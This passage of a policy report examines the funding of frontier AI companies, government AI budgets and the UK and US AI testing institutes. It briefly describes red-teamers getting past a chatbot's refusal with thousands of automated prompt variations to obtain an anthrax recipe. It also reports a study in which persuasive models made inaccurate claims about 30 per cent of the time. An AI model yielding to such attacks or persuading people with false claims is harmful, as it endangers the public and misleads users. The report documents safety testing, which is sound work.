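He wanted to go from 600 graphics chips to 5,000, at a cost of up to $12 million plus $5 million to $6 million in running costs over the next year. Donors could have paid that, but they were much less likely to fund hardware spending that grew exponentially every year, even though Sutskever believed that less than $10 billion of hardware could ultimately be enough to build AGI. OpenAI published these emails while fighting a lawsuit from Musk, so it had reason to make the change look unavoidable, but the emails date from before the dispute.

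OpenAI's founders considered government involvement. In July 2017, Brockman planned for OpenAI to be a non-profit until the end of that year, a for-profit company from 2018, and later a "Government project (when: ??)". *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government* (Kanchwala, 2026) summarises a report that Altman sought billions of dollars in federal funding in 2017 by telling officials that China had started a Manhattan Project for AGI. Intelligence agencies found no evidence of such a project.

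In March 2019, OpenAI set up a for-profit company under the non-profit's control, saying it knew of no existing legal structure that struck the right balance. The new company capped investors' profits at 100 times their investment, so $10 million could still return $1 billion, as TechCrunch pointed out. It raised over $100 million and then $1 billion from Microsoft. In October 2019, Altman said OpenAI would probably need more capital than any non-profit had ever raised (Vanian, 2019).

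Public budgets were not obviously larger. In 2019 the White House requested about $970 million for all civilian AI research the following year, slightly less than Microsoft's single investment. DARPA (2018) had announced more than $2 billion for AI, but that money was for the military's needs and was spread across many projects.

Musk sued OpenAI in 2024 for abandoning its non-profit model and lost in May 2026 (Fortune, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in suit against OpenAI*, 2026). After a restructuring in 2025, the non-profit held shares worth about $130 billion (Taylor, *Built to benefit everyone*, 2025). That is about 950 times the cash its donors gave, though much of the value came from investors' money and the staff's work.

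### Anthropic's first investors

Dario Amodei, his sister Daniela and several colleagues left OpenAI and founded Anthropic in 2021. They argued that researchers needed to have the most capable models to study in order to make such models safe. Training these models cost more than the founders could expect from donations, so they set up a public benefit corporation, which can take investors' money but must also pursue a stated public purpose.

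Anthropic raised $124 million in May 2021. Tallinn led the round, which included Eric Schmidt and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, whose foundation had earlier given money to OpenAI. In April 2022 Anthropic raised another $580 million, about $500 million of it from Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, who had promised to give away most of his fortune.

In about a year, Anthropic got five times as much from investors as OpenAI ever received in cash donations. Some of those investors also gave to charity. Rich people worried about AI were apparently willing to risk far more when they might get it back. But this source of money was less secure than it looked. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted Bankman-Fried of stealing from its customers. Bankruptcy administrators sold FTX's Anthropic shares for about $1.3 billion in 2024 to help repay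 them.

### Where the parts of a modern model came from

Public grants paid for many of the methods models use to learn, while companies paid for the design most models now use and for training models of that design at large scale.

| Part of today's systems | Where researchers developed it | Who paid |
|---|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the method of working out how to adjust a network's weights (popularised in 1986) | University of California, San Diego, and Carnegie Mellon | US Navy and a private foundation |
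| Modern reinforcement learning (from the late 1970s) | University of Massachusetts | US Air Force, then other public funders |
| Convolutional networks for images (1989) | Bell Laboratories | AT&T |
| Attention, which lets a network weigh the relevant words in a passage (2014) | University of Montreal | Mainly Canadian research councils and CIFAR |
| The transformer (2017) | Google | Google |
| Training from human preferences (2017) | OpenAI and DeepMind | OpenAI's donors and Google |
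| GPT-1 and GPT-2 (2018–19) | OpenAI | Mostly donors |
| GPT-3 (2020) | OpenAI | Investors, mainly Microsoft |

The transformer shows how closely public and private research were connected. Earlier language networks read a passage one word at a time. In "Attention Is All You Need", eight Google researchers replaced this process with attention, a method that Bengio's group in Montreal had developed with public money. Chips could then process all the words of a training passage at once, which made much larger models practical. The researchers trained their best model in three and a half days on eight chips. A university could have afforded that, so Google's advantage at this stage was less its money than the people it had hired and the practical problem it wanted to solve, machine translation.

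Donors also paid for most of OpenAI's work on its first two GPT models, a larger role than its later appeals for capital suggest. The cloud company Lambda estimated that the final training run of GPT-3 used computing power worth only about $4.6 million. OpenAI needed investors to cover what that estimate leaves out: salaries, failed experiments and the larger models it already wanted to build.

Governments' results depended heavily on how they spent the money. Strategic Computing and the Fifth Generation project together cost about $1.4 billion and missed their main goals, while modest grants with few conditions sustained research on the ideas that worked. This does not show that small grants are always better, because nobody has counted how many of them failed, and they could not have paid for training GPT-3. Private investors largely avoided neural networks until the networks won contests,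 and before then they lost money on LISP machines.

Companies paid for some research whose benefits they couldn't keep to themselves. Google published the transformer, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models, which became Google's most serious competition. Arrow's theory predicts that such leaks will discourage private research, but Google funded this work because better translation was worth paying for even if rivals learned from it.

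## Money and computing power in 2026

Google researchers trained their best transformer on eight chips in 2017. By March 2025, the largest known AI computer contained 200,000 chips and belonged to xAI, a company Elon Musk had started two years earlier. No government or university had anything as powerful, although the US government still owned the leading machine in 2019.

### Who owns the computers

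In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz, Sanders and colleagues (2025) gathered public information on about 500 large AI computers from 2019 to early 2025. They included systems that were on one campus, used chips suited to training AI models and, when they opened, had at least 1 per cent of the performance of the world's leading system. They found most of them through company announcements, the Top500 ranking of supercomputers, and a database of notable AI models. They classed each owner as private, public (a government or university) or mixed.

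Companies owned less than 40 per cent of total performance in 2019 and about 80 per cent in 2025, while the public share fell from about 60 per cent to about 15 per cent. Epoch AI, a research group whose staff worked on the study, estimates that private capacity grew by a factor of 2.7 a year and public capacity by a factor of 1.8. If companies started with 2 units of computing power and the public sector with 3, after five years at those rates companies would have 287 units and the public sector 57. The public share would fall from 60 per cent to less than 20, even though public capacity would have grown nineteenfold.

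The leading machines show the same change. In 2019 the best was Summit, which cost about $200 million in 2025 prices and was housed at the US Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory. Pilz and colleagues put the hardware cost of xAI's Colossus at $7 billion, though they expect one in ten of their cost estimates to be wrong by more than a factor of three. El Capitan, the largest known public system, had 22 per cent of Colossus's performance.

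The dataset behind these shares covers only 10 to 20 per cent of the world's AI supercomputer capacity, with about half of Meta's and none of Apple's, so one large addition could shift the percentages noticeably. Governments publish more about their computers than companies do, so the missing machines are probably mostly private and the real private share may be higher. A more important limit is that the shares are based on who owns a computer, who may not be the one using it. For example, a university without a large machine can rent time on Amazon's.

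Epoch AI has since made a broader count, based on sales of AI chips instead of individual machines. It estimates that Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Google alone holds around a quarter of the computing power sold since 2022, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?* The count doesn't list publicly owned computing power separately, so it doesn't directly update the 80 per cent figure. Much of the remaining 29 per cent also belongs to companies, such as smaller cloud providers and Chinese technology firms. About 15 per cent of Nvidia's AI sales in 2025 went to what it calls "sovereign AI", or projects supported by governments outside the United States, but Epoch AI thinks companies own most of those too.

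OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the computing power they use. OpenAI rents mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic from Amazon and Google. The cloud companies also need chips for other purposes, including choosing advertisements and serving other customers. Epoch AI estimates that most AI computing power does not go to the top frontier developers. A government that wanted to match one of these developers would therefore need much less computing power than the whole industry has.

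### What the companies spend

Capital spending is money spent on long-lasting assets such as buildings and computers. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) tracks the capital spending forecasts that the four largest spenders give investors for the year.

| Company | 2026 forecast, as of January | 2026 forecast, as of October |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | $220 billion |
| Google | $175–185 billion | $195–205 billion |
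| Microsoft | at least $140 billion (estimate) | $170 billion |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | $135–145 billion |
| Total | at least $640 billion | $720–740 billion |

That is roughly three times what the four spent two years earlier, and most of it is for AI, according to International Business Times' *Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle* (2026). Some of Amazon's spending goes to warehouses. Oracle expects to spend another $90 billion to $95 billion in its 2027 financial year. Fitzgerald thinks the four could together spend $1 trillion in 2027.

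Until recently these companies could pay for their data centres out of profits from advertising, software and shopping. In the first nine months of 2026, the four and Oracle spent $556.9 billion on capital investment, more than the $542.9 billion in cash their businesses generated. Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout* (2026) reports that this was the first such shortfall since 2011. The companies cut share buybacks by 83 per cent and turned to outside investors. In October Meta (2026) announced plans to raise about $95 billion by selling shares, $60 billion of it through a programme it had not yet arranged.

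Private funding now depends more on investors' patience than it did when the companies could cover the cost themselves. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* (2026) reports a Bank of America survey from November 2026 in which 52 per cent of fund managers expected at least one of the big cloud companies to announce a spending cut within six months. Only 16 per cent wanted companies in general to invest more. A cut would take time to have its full effect, because Google alone has committed to $924 billion of future purchases. Even if the four companies halved their spending, they would still spend more than $350 billion a year.

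### What investors gave OpenAI and Anthropic

OpenAI raised about $122 billion in a round that closed in March 2026. Amazon, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank promised $110 billion of it, though part of Amazon's share was conditional. The round was about 890 times the total cash OpenAI had ever received from donors. By the autumn OpenAI was seeking more money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026).

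Anthropic raised $30 billion from private investors in February 2026 and sold shares to the public in November. The public sale totaled $81.3 billion, of which about $2 billion went to existing shareholders. Seven technology companies bought another $26 billion of shares at the same price, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO* (2026). Most reports called Anthropic's stock market debut the largest ever, ahead of the $75 billion raised in June by Musk's SpaceX, which by then owned xAI. Anews' *Anthropic shares rise over 30% in market debut* (2026) ranks SpaceX first, because its total reached $86.25 billion after the banks sold additional shares.

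Anthropic needs money because it has committed to spending about $895 billion on computing power and infrastructure, with about $70 billion due within a year. Its revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $17 billion. A year of revenue at that rate would be about $68 billion, roughly enough to cover the payments due but not salaries as well.

Adding these rounds to the big technology companies' capital spending would count some money twice. Google and Nvidia each bought $10 billion of the new Anthropic shares, and both supply Anthropic. If Anthropic spends Google's $10 billion to rent Google's computers, the total would include that money once as an investment in Anthropic and again as Google's spending on chips. Such deals also make the companies' finances depend on one another. Amazon (2026) reported $53.4 billion of non-operating income in one quarter, mostly from the rising value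 of its investments in Anthropic. A fall in Anthropic's shares could therefore hurt the companies it relies on for computing power.

The shares that the seven companies bought in Anthropic generally carry no votes, so the companies are funding frontier AI without gaining a formal say in how Anthropic develops it. A supplier of scarce chips, however, has other ways to influence Anthropic.

### Public research budgets

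US federal agencies outside defence budgeted about $3.3 billion for AI research in the 2025 financial year. By the autumn of 2026, Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle were together spending $2.5 billion a day on property and equipment, which equals that annual budget about every 32 hours.

The two figures are not directly comparable because research grants mostly pay people, while capital spending mostly buys machines that the company will use to serve paying customers. The federal figure also omits the Pentagon, which asked for $13.4 billion for autonomous systems in 2026, much of it for drones and other vehicles. Comparing federal spending with what the government's own advisers recommended is a fairer test of its effort.

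In 2021 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress had created and Eric Schmidt chaired, recommended doubling non-defence spending on AI research every year, from $2 billion in 2022 to $32 billion in 2026. The 2025 budget would then have been $16 billion, nearly five times the actual amount. Schmidt wanted the government to pay for far more AI research, though he may have doubted that officials could set the limits on AI. A bipartisan group of senators endorsed the $32 billion target in May 2024, but Congress never came close to providing it.

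### What governments are building

Governments have also announced computers and AI programmes of their own. The headline sums are often much larger than the money behind them.

| Programme | Headline sum | Money behind it |
|---|---|---|
| US Genesis Mission | None in the founding order | About $320 million announced in December 2025; $293 million offered in March 2026 |
| US National AI Research Resource | $2.6 billion over six years, proposed in 2023 | A pilot using agencies' existing budgets and company donations |
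| European AI gigafactories | €20 billion | Private investors are to pay most of the cost |
| British public computing | Up to £2 billion by 2030 | £225 million for Isambard-AI, the largest machine so far |
| IndiaAI Mission | ₹103.7 billion (about $1.25 billion) over five years | ₹8 billion (about $90 million) in the revised 2025–26 budget |
| Chinese state funds | ¥344 billion for chips and ¥60 billion for AI | Capital for investment over many years |

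President Trump launched the Genesis Mission in November 2025 to connect the Energy Department's laboratories, scientific data and supercomputers, so that AI could speed up research in areas such as fusion and new materials. It is the closest thing the United States has to a national AI project, but it aims to use AI in science, not to build a rival to the leading commercial models. It also depends heavily on companies. The chipmaker AMD and its partners agreed to supply equipment and capital for two machines at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in return for a share of the computing time. Nvidia and Oracle are building a system with 100,000 chips at Argonne National Laboratory under a similar arrangement.

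The National AI Research Resource is for academics who cannot afford to rent enough computing power. An official task force designed it in 2023, and the National Science Foundation opened a pilot in January 2024 without the $2.6 billion the task force had proposed. Nvidia promised the pilot $30 million in support, and Microsoft promised $20 million in computing credits. These are large sums for university research, but they leave public researchers partly reliant on gifts from the companies whose products they may want to examine.

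The European Commission announced its gigafactories in February 2025. It wants up to five, each with around 100,000 advanced chips. Colossus had about twice as many by March 2025, though the European chips will be newer. Under the rules member states agreed, the European Union would pay up to 17 per cent of the capital cost, national governments would at least match its contribution, and private investors would cover the rest. Europe's completed public machines are smaller. JUPITER, which opened in Germany in 2025, has about 24,000 AI chips and cost roughly €500 million, including several years of operation.

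In August 2024 a new British government shelved £1.3 billion of computing projects that its predecessor had promised but not funded, including an £800 million supercomputer in Edinburgh. Ten months later it put £750 million back into the Edinburgh machine. A company planning a two-year construction project, by contrast, can expect its budget to stay the same throughout. Isambard-AI, in Bristol, is useful for academic work and for testing models, but its 5,448 chips are fewer than 3 per cent of the number Colossus had in early 2025.

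India pays for computing power without owning much of it. Private companies supply the chips, about 38,000 by late 2025, and the government subsidises the price for start-ups and researchers. This gets money to users quickly, but India spent far less than it planned in 2025–26, cutting the IndiaAI Mission's budget from ₹20 billion to ₹8 billion.

China is the main exception to the pattern of small public budgets. Its third national chip fund, set up in 2024 by the finance ministry and state banks, has ¥344 billion (about $47 billion). In mid-2025, Bank of America analysts forecast that China's AI capital spending would reach ¥600 billion to ¥700 billion that year, with up to ¥400 billion coming from government sources. At the upper figure, the state would have paid for more than half of the total. The government's share is hard to define, however, because many of China's banks and telecommunications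 firms are state-owned. Private money also paid for some of China's best models. DeepSeek, whose cheap and capable models surprised American investors in January 2025, grew out of a hedge fund.

### Gulf money in private companies

Some of the "private" money in American AI comes from foreign governments. When FTX's administrators began selling its Anthropic shares in 2024, a subsidiary of Mubadala, an Abu Dhabi sovereign wealth fund, was the largest buyer and paid about $500 million. Mubadala and the Emirati AI company G42 founded the investment firm MGX the same year. MGX has since invested in OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, and was one of the four original investors in the Stargate data-centre project. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed, is also the national security adviser of the United Arab Emirates. Qatar's sovereign fund owns shares in Anthropic, and HUMAIN, a company owned by Saudi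 Arabia's sovereign fund, invested $3 billion in xAI.

Statistics on private investment usually count all of this as private because the company receiving it is private. Data on computing power can also miss state funding. Pilz and colleagues class a private project as mixed only if a government provides more than a quarter of the funding, so a project that gets a fifth of its money from a state would still be classed as private. Epoch AI lists the planned Stargate campus in Abu Dhabi and HUMAIN's Saudi data centres as mixed. It lists a planned data centre at Neom as private because a company called DataVolt would own it, although Neom is a development of the Saudi sovereign fund.

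A sovereign fund may want only a financial return, or it may also want chips, expertise and influence for the state that owns it. Dario Amodei distinguished between these aims in a July 2025 memo to Anthropic's staff, which *Wired* published. He expected Gulf investment to enrich dictators, but thought Anthropic would struggle to stay at the frontier without it. He still opposed large training clusters in the region, because control of the hardware could give authoritarian governments military power or leverage over democracies. The distinction is sensible because a minority shareholder cannot shut down a data centre in the United States, but it is harder to maintain if a company needs new money from the same investor every year.

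The Gulf states have also funded frontier AI, mostly by buying stakes in companies that other people run, so governments have not left it entirely to private wealth.

### An Apollo-sized budget

Apollo took about 0.4 per cent of American output at its peak in 1966, when it cost just under $3 billion in an economy of about $815 billion. American output in 2026 is roughly $32 trillion, so the same effort today would cost:

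0.004 × $32 trillion = $128 billion a year

The table compares that with the other sums in this section.

| | Amount | Share of US output |
|---|---|---|
| Capital spending by Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta, 2026 | about $730 billion | 2.3% |
| One peak year of Apollo, at today's scale | $128 billion | 0.4% |
| OpenAI's early 2026 round | $122 billion | 0.4% |
| Anthropic's computing commitments due within a year | about $70 billion | 0.2% |
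| The commission's research target for 2026 | $32 billion | 0.1% |
| Non-defence federal AI research, 2025 | $3.3 billion | 0.01% |

The four companies are spending nearly six times as much, relative to the economy, as the Apollo program did at its peak. This comparison overstates their lead somewhat, because some of what they build is abroad or unrelated to AI. They also expect to earn the money back, which nobody expected of Apollo.

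But a government could have a frontier model by spending about as much as one frontier developer, rather than outspending all four. An Apollo-sized budget would cover Anthropic's computing bills for the coming year with $58 billion to spare. That budget would be a little under 2 per cent of the roughly $7 trillion the federal government spent in 2025. Congress has funded technology on a large scale before, including $52.7 billion for the semiconductor industry in 2022. The US government could afford to build frontier AI but has chosen not to.

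Most other governments have less choice. At 0.4 per cent of output, the European Union could raise about $85 billion a year and China about $80 billion, so either could afford a programme on Anthropic's scale. Britain and India could each raise about $16 billion. Spending $70 billion a year would cost Britain the equivalent of about three-quarters of its defence budget. A country of that size would need partners, an assumption behind both Belfield's allied project and the proposed "Airbus for AI".

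Governments can reasonably choose not to fund frontier AI development while investors are so willing to. That also means taxpayers will lose much less if the boom ends badly. Governments do contribute indirectly through tax breaks. Virginia, which has more data centres than any other state, gave up $928 million in sales tax on their equipment in the 2023 financial year, according to the state legislature's auditors. A few hundred million dollars of public money would achieve much more in research that investors neglect than in competing to buy chips.

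A government that changed its mind could also no longer buy a place at the frontier quickly. Companies have already reserved much of the future supply of chips, data centres and electricity. Pilz and colleagues calculated that, if past trends continue, the leading AI computer of 2030 would need 9 gigawatts of power, the output of about nine nuclear reactors. The state could outbid the companies or use its legal powers to get supplies before them. But it would still need people who know how to train a frontier model, and nearly all of them already work for the companies.

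## Government staff, pay and testing institutes

A government that only wants to check frontier models needs far fewer specialists than one that wants to build them. Even so, a testing institute may have too few specialists, too little money for staff and compute, too little access to the models, or no authority to act on what it finds. Skeptics usually call all of this a lack of talent, but the problems need different remedies. Higher salaries won't help if a company refuses to show testers its model, and a law compelling access is of little use if nobody at the institute can run the tests.

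Britain and the United States announced testing institutes within days of each other in November 2023. The two do similar work but have had very different budgets and political support.

### Pay, hiring and clearance in Washington

Most US federal salaries are capped at a little under $200,000 a year, and even special rates for scarce specialists usually top out near $250,000. The Wall Street Journal reported at the end of 2025 that OpenAI's share-based pay averaged about $1.5 million per employee. A typical OpenAI employee who moved to the government could therefore lose more than five-sixths of their income.

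Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, told a House committee in July 2026 that the experts needed to test AI models could easily earn more in the private sector. He wanted the government to recruit talented people for limited "tours of duty" and said this would take more money, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*.

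Pay is only part of the difficulty of hiring AI specialists into government. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) interviewed officials and outside experts for *Building AI Surge Capacity* (2025), a study of how quickly the government could bring in specialists during an AI emergency. The study examines three promising ways to hire them.

| Hiring route | Advantage | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Loans of staff under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act | The agency and the employer can share the cost | For-profit companies can't take part |
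| Expert or consultant appointments | Open to people from companies | They can't do work that regular staff already do |
| Schedule A appointments | Fewer limits on what the person does | No way to share the cost |

All three routinely take three to six months, and security clearance adds to the delay. A Secret clearance typically takes several months, and the highest level can take more than a year. An engineer whom an agency approached on the first day of a crisis might not see classified evidence until the crisis was over.

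Some people could not get a security clearance. Only US citizens are eligible for many clearances, while most people with doctoral-level AI training in the United States were born abroad. Past drug use can also disqualify applicants or put them off. Those who qualify may own shares or options in an AI company, which could create a conflict of interest. Few people want to sell these holdings for a few months of public service, especially if the rules also restrict their work afterwards.

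LawAI found expertise inside government at CAISI, DARPA, the National Security Agency and the Energy Department's laboratories, but mostly in small teams with competing priorities. The Department of Homeland Security hired about 50 AI specialists in 2024, and some have since left. People who understand both AI and a second field, such as biology or cybersecurity, are especially rare. The exact size of the shortage is unknown because no agency keeps a full list of the government's AI security experts. In 2023, the Government Accountability Office found that the Pentagon had trouble identifying its own AI workforce.

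These findings apply most strongly to emergencies, which were LawAI's subject. A permanent institute can start hiring and clearing people long before it needs them. LawAI also argues that employing hundreds of specialists at competitive salaries would be prohibitively expensive, and probably impossible under existing pay ceilings. The ceilings are a real obstacle, but the cost is less of one. Paying 300 people $1.5 million each would cost $450 million a year, less than 0.01 per cent of federal spending. Persuading Congress to pay civil servants nearly four times the president's salary may be harder than finding the money.

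*Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025), the think tank CNAS's report on managing AI risks, says that a handful of companies hold most of the technical expertise in advanced AI, but that companies lack national-security expertise and have little commercial reason to manage risks to the country. A company's engineers may know how to make a model refuse questions about anthrax without knowing which answers would help someone produce it. Government scientists are more likely to know that, so moving all the checking to industry would leave it short of national-security expertise.

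### How Britain hired its testers

Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, met Sam Altman, Dario Amodei and Demis Hassabis at Downing Street in 2023. He recalled them saying AI was advancing faster than even they had expected, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). The government set up a taskforce that year and turned it into the institute now known as UK AISI. Its technical staff grew from just over 30 in May 2024 to more than 100.

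British law normally requires civil service jobs to go to the winner of a fair and open competition. This was a problem for UK AISI because AI specialists are used to going from application to first day in about a week. According to the Civil Service Commission's *Supporting urgent and specialist recruitment to meet a government priority* (2026), UK AISI asked the commission, which regulates civil service recruitment, for help in 2024. The law allows exceptions where the needs of the service justify them. The commission tried approving whole classes of job in advance instead of considering each appointment separately. UK AISI could then recruit a small number of people directly into those jobs, as long as it interviewed them on their technical skills and behaviour and reported how it used the exception. The commission later raised the limit and offered the same arrangement to other public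 bodies.

According to its careers page, UK AISI can hire people of almost any nationality for technical work and sponsor their visas. Some jobs, but not all, require security vetting, and applicants for those must usually have lived in Britain for at least two years. The institute can therefore hire many people whom citizenship rules keep out of classified work for the US government.

Most technical staff at AISI earn between £65,000 and £145,000 a year, according to its *Expression of Interest*, an open invitation to researchers. This pay combines an ordinary civil service salary with a technical allowance. At the top level, an allowance of £70,395 nearly doubles the £74,605 salary, and the employer's pension contribution, at 28.97 per cent of the basic salary, adds about £21,600 more.

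Even £145,000, about $195,000, is well below the top federal rate in the United States. Senior leaders can earn more, but many staff turned down packages worth millions at AI companies, according to The New York Times. Xander Davies, who leads the team that tries to break models' safeguards, joined at the start of his career instead of taking a technology job in San Francisco. Ian Hogarth, the investor who chairs UK AISI, sold his shares in Anthropic to avoid a conflict of interest. Anthropic was worth about $4 billion in early 2023, and by May 2026 it was expecting a valuation of perhaps $900 billion.

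Britain's experience suggests that governments can recruit good people without matching company pay, but it doesn't show that pay is unimportant. Salaries are generally lower in London than in San Francisco, so recruits there may give up less, and an institute of 100 needs only a small share of the people who might be interested. A public laboratory with several thousand staff could not rely so heavily on people willing to give up most of their income.

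Keeping senior people may also be harder than attracting them. Geoffrey Irving, who had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, has stepped down as UK AISI's chief scientist but still advises the institute. In *Reflections on AISI* he praised its staff and their access to senior officials, and he encouraged other research leaders to join. Yarin Gal, an Oxford professor, has also left his post as research director. A recent advertisement for a job working on pay listed progress on senior salaries and technical allowances among the signs of success, so managers had evidently not settled senior pay.

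### What the testers found

Before a company releases a model, UK AISI's staff may try to get past its safeguards. The New York Times watched four of them ask a chatbot for instructions for making anthrax. The chatbot refused, so they used a program to send it thousands of variations of the request until it gave them a list of equipment and a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking advice from OpenAI's newest chatbot. UK AISI says it has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Staff report the gaps to the developer, which tries to close them, and then staff test the safeguards again.

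The staff also measure what models can do without trickery. One test is a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, which would take a skilled human hacker about 20 hours. In spring 2026, they found that models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much more quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos that April, UK AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access, and it published its findings six days later.

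When a company releases a model, it usually publishes a system card describing how it tested the model and what it found. OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's for Mythos and Fable credit UK AISI with finding several weaknesses and CAISI with none, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This is good evidence of UK AISI's competence, since a company has little reason to invent flaws in its own product. It is weaker evidence against CAISI, because its findings may be classified or the companies may have left them out.

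UK AISI has no regulatory power, so it depends on the companies' consent for all of this. The companies do not tell it how they train their models, so it may be unable to work out why a safeguard fails or whether a dangerous ability came from a particular part of the training. It also shares much of its research only with certain agencies and companies, so outsiders can't always judge how good its tests are.

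An institute that depends on a developer's goodwill for access may also be reluctant to embarrass that developer or ask for powers over it. In *The UK's AI Security Institute*, the journalist Ros Taylor (2026) describes the institute as treading a delicate path as demands for regulation grow. It has published findings of flaws in every leading model, which suggests it is still willing to criticise developers, but outsiders can't know which criticisms it has withheld.

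UK AISI partly makes up for its lack of legal power with domestic influence. It works with the National Cyber Security Centre, and its staff have unusually direct access to the prime minister. Jade Leung, who previously led OpenAI's governance team, advised the prime minister on AI while serving as UK AISI's chief technology officer. In September 2026 she became vice-chair of UK AISI and security adviser to a government AI taskforce, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

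UK AISI's leadership has changed several times. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* reports that Adam Beaumont, formerly the chief AI officer of the intelligence agency GCHQ, replaced Oliver Ilott in 2025. The *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026) shows that the institute had two new directors by November 2026. But it has survived two changes of prime minister and a change of governing party.

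### How persuasive is AI?

UK AISI also does research beyond testing companies' latest models. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (June 2026), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues at UK AISI, Oxford and elsewhere found that AI was more persuasive than debating champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The donations are stronger evidence of persuasion, because people may tell a researcher they have changed their mind without being willing to give money.

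An earlier study by Hackenburg and colleagues, "The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI" (2025), helps explain what makes a chatbot persuasive. Nearly 77,000 people in Britain discussed political questions with one of 19 models, covering 707 issues in all, and the researchers measured how far their opinions moved. Additional training in persuasion made models up to 51 per cent more persuasive, and changing their instructions up to 27 per cent. Tailoring the arguments to the individual and using a larger model both mattered less than many people had feared.

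The most persuasive models gave people many facts and figures. The most persuasive combination of methods moved opinions by about 16 points on a 100-point scale, but roughly 30 per cent of the checkable claims the models made under it were inaccurate. The researchers also found that methods that made models more persuasive generally tended to make them less accurate.

The effect on real politics could be much smaller, because people in an experiment agree to talk to a chatbot, which voters may not do during an election campaign. Still, this was difficult, large-scale research, and it was useful to people who neither make nor buy the models. A company has little commercial reason to publish a study showing how to make its product better at misleading people. The work also shows that a government institute can do original research as well as run tests, although university researchers did some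 of it.

### The Alignment Project

UK AISI also pays outsiders to do safety research. Its Alignment Project offers grants of up to £1 million for work on making AI systems behave as people intend, according to the UK government. Amazon's cloud business agreed to provide up to £5 million of computing credits so that academics could run larger experiments than they normally can. Yoshua Bengio is one of the project's expert advisers.

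The programme began in July 2025 with £15 million. By February 2026 its total funding had reached £27 million, and the programme had chosen 60 projects to fund. If it spent all the money on them, they would get an average of £450,000 each, which could pay a small university team for several years.

The early supporters of the AI Security Institute's safety programme included Canada's AI safety institute, the British research agency ARIA, Amazon's cloud business and Schmidt Sciences, according to My Research Connect's *AI Security Institute Opens £15 Million Funding Programme*. OpenAI later gave $7.5 million. Eric Schmidt said in 2023 that nobody in government could get AI right, but Schmidt Sciences, his and his wife Wendy's philanthropy, was soon helping to pay for this government-run programme.

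Through the Alignment Project, donors and companies can fund safety research while public officials and their advisers select the projects, so safety work need not be entirely private or entirely public. This gives the companies less control than if they hired the researchers themselves. It is too early to judge the results, because most projects have barely started and alignment research often takes years to produce anything a developer can use.

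### CAISI's work and its political troubles

CAISI began as the US AI Safety Institute under President Biden, and the Trump administration kept it under a new name. It had just over 20 staff when LawAI examined it in 2025. Transformer describes CAISI's technical talent as some of the strongest in Washington. CAISI's head of AI safety, Paul Christiano, previously led research at OpenAI on aligning language models. CAISI therefore does not fit Dean Ball's remark that he knew nobody in the Trump administration with frontier AI experience, though the remark may be accurate about the White House.

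CAISI's small team had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some on unreleased models (Edwards, 2026, *CAISI Signs Frontier AI Testing Agreements With 3 Companies*). Developers often gave it versions with the safeguards reduced or removed, which lets testers find out what a model can do, not just whether it refuses to answer. New agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Elon Musk's xAI allowed testing in classified settings, where government specialists can compare a model's answers with secret information about weapons. CAISI has also published assessments of Chinese models, including DeepSeek's V4 Pro.

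Its troubles in 2026 had little to do with the quality of its staff. In April the White House forced out its new director, Collin Burns, four days after he started. Burns was a former Anthropic researcher, so the government had managed to recruit an expert from a frontier developer. Transformer attributes his removal partly to the administration's hostility to Anthropic.

In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments while the administration carried out a new executive order, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. They had also made CAISI take down an announcement of its agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI. OpenAI and other companies that CAISI tests urged the administration to preserve its role. They already knew its staff and methods, and a process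 controlled by security agencies might delay their releases.

CAISI also had little influence on the year's most important decision about a frontier model. It seems to have tested Anthropic's new model a few days before the government forced the company to take it offline. Chris Fall, who had replaced Burns, reportedly received a briefing on what the model could do. But Transformer found that the outcome depended much more on which presidential advisers and business leaders prevailed than on CAISI's tests.

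Fall resigned in July after three months, and the administration did not say why, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. The head of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), CAISI's parent body, took over temporarily. That month the White House also left CAISI out of Gold Eagle, a new programme for coordinating reports of security weaknesses. In the autumn the administration renamed CAISI the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, using the president's preferred term for AI.

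By October the White House was planning to bring three of CAISI's senior officials under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. The Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, published in November, cites two former officials who did not want to be named as saying that officials had asked staff to report informally to a White House office. CAISI still had no permanent director.

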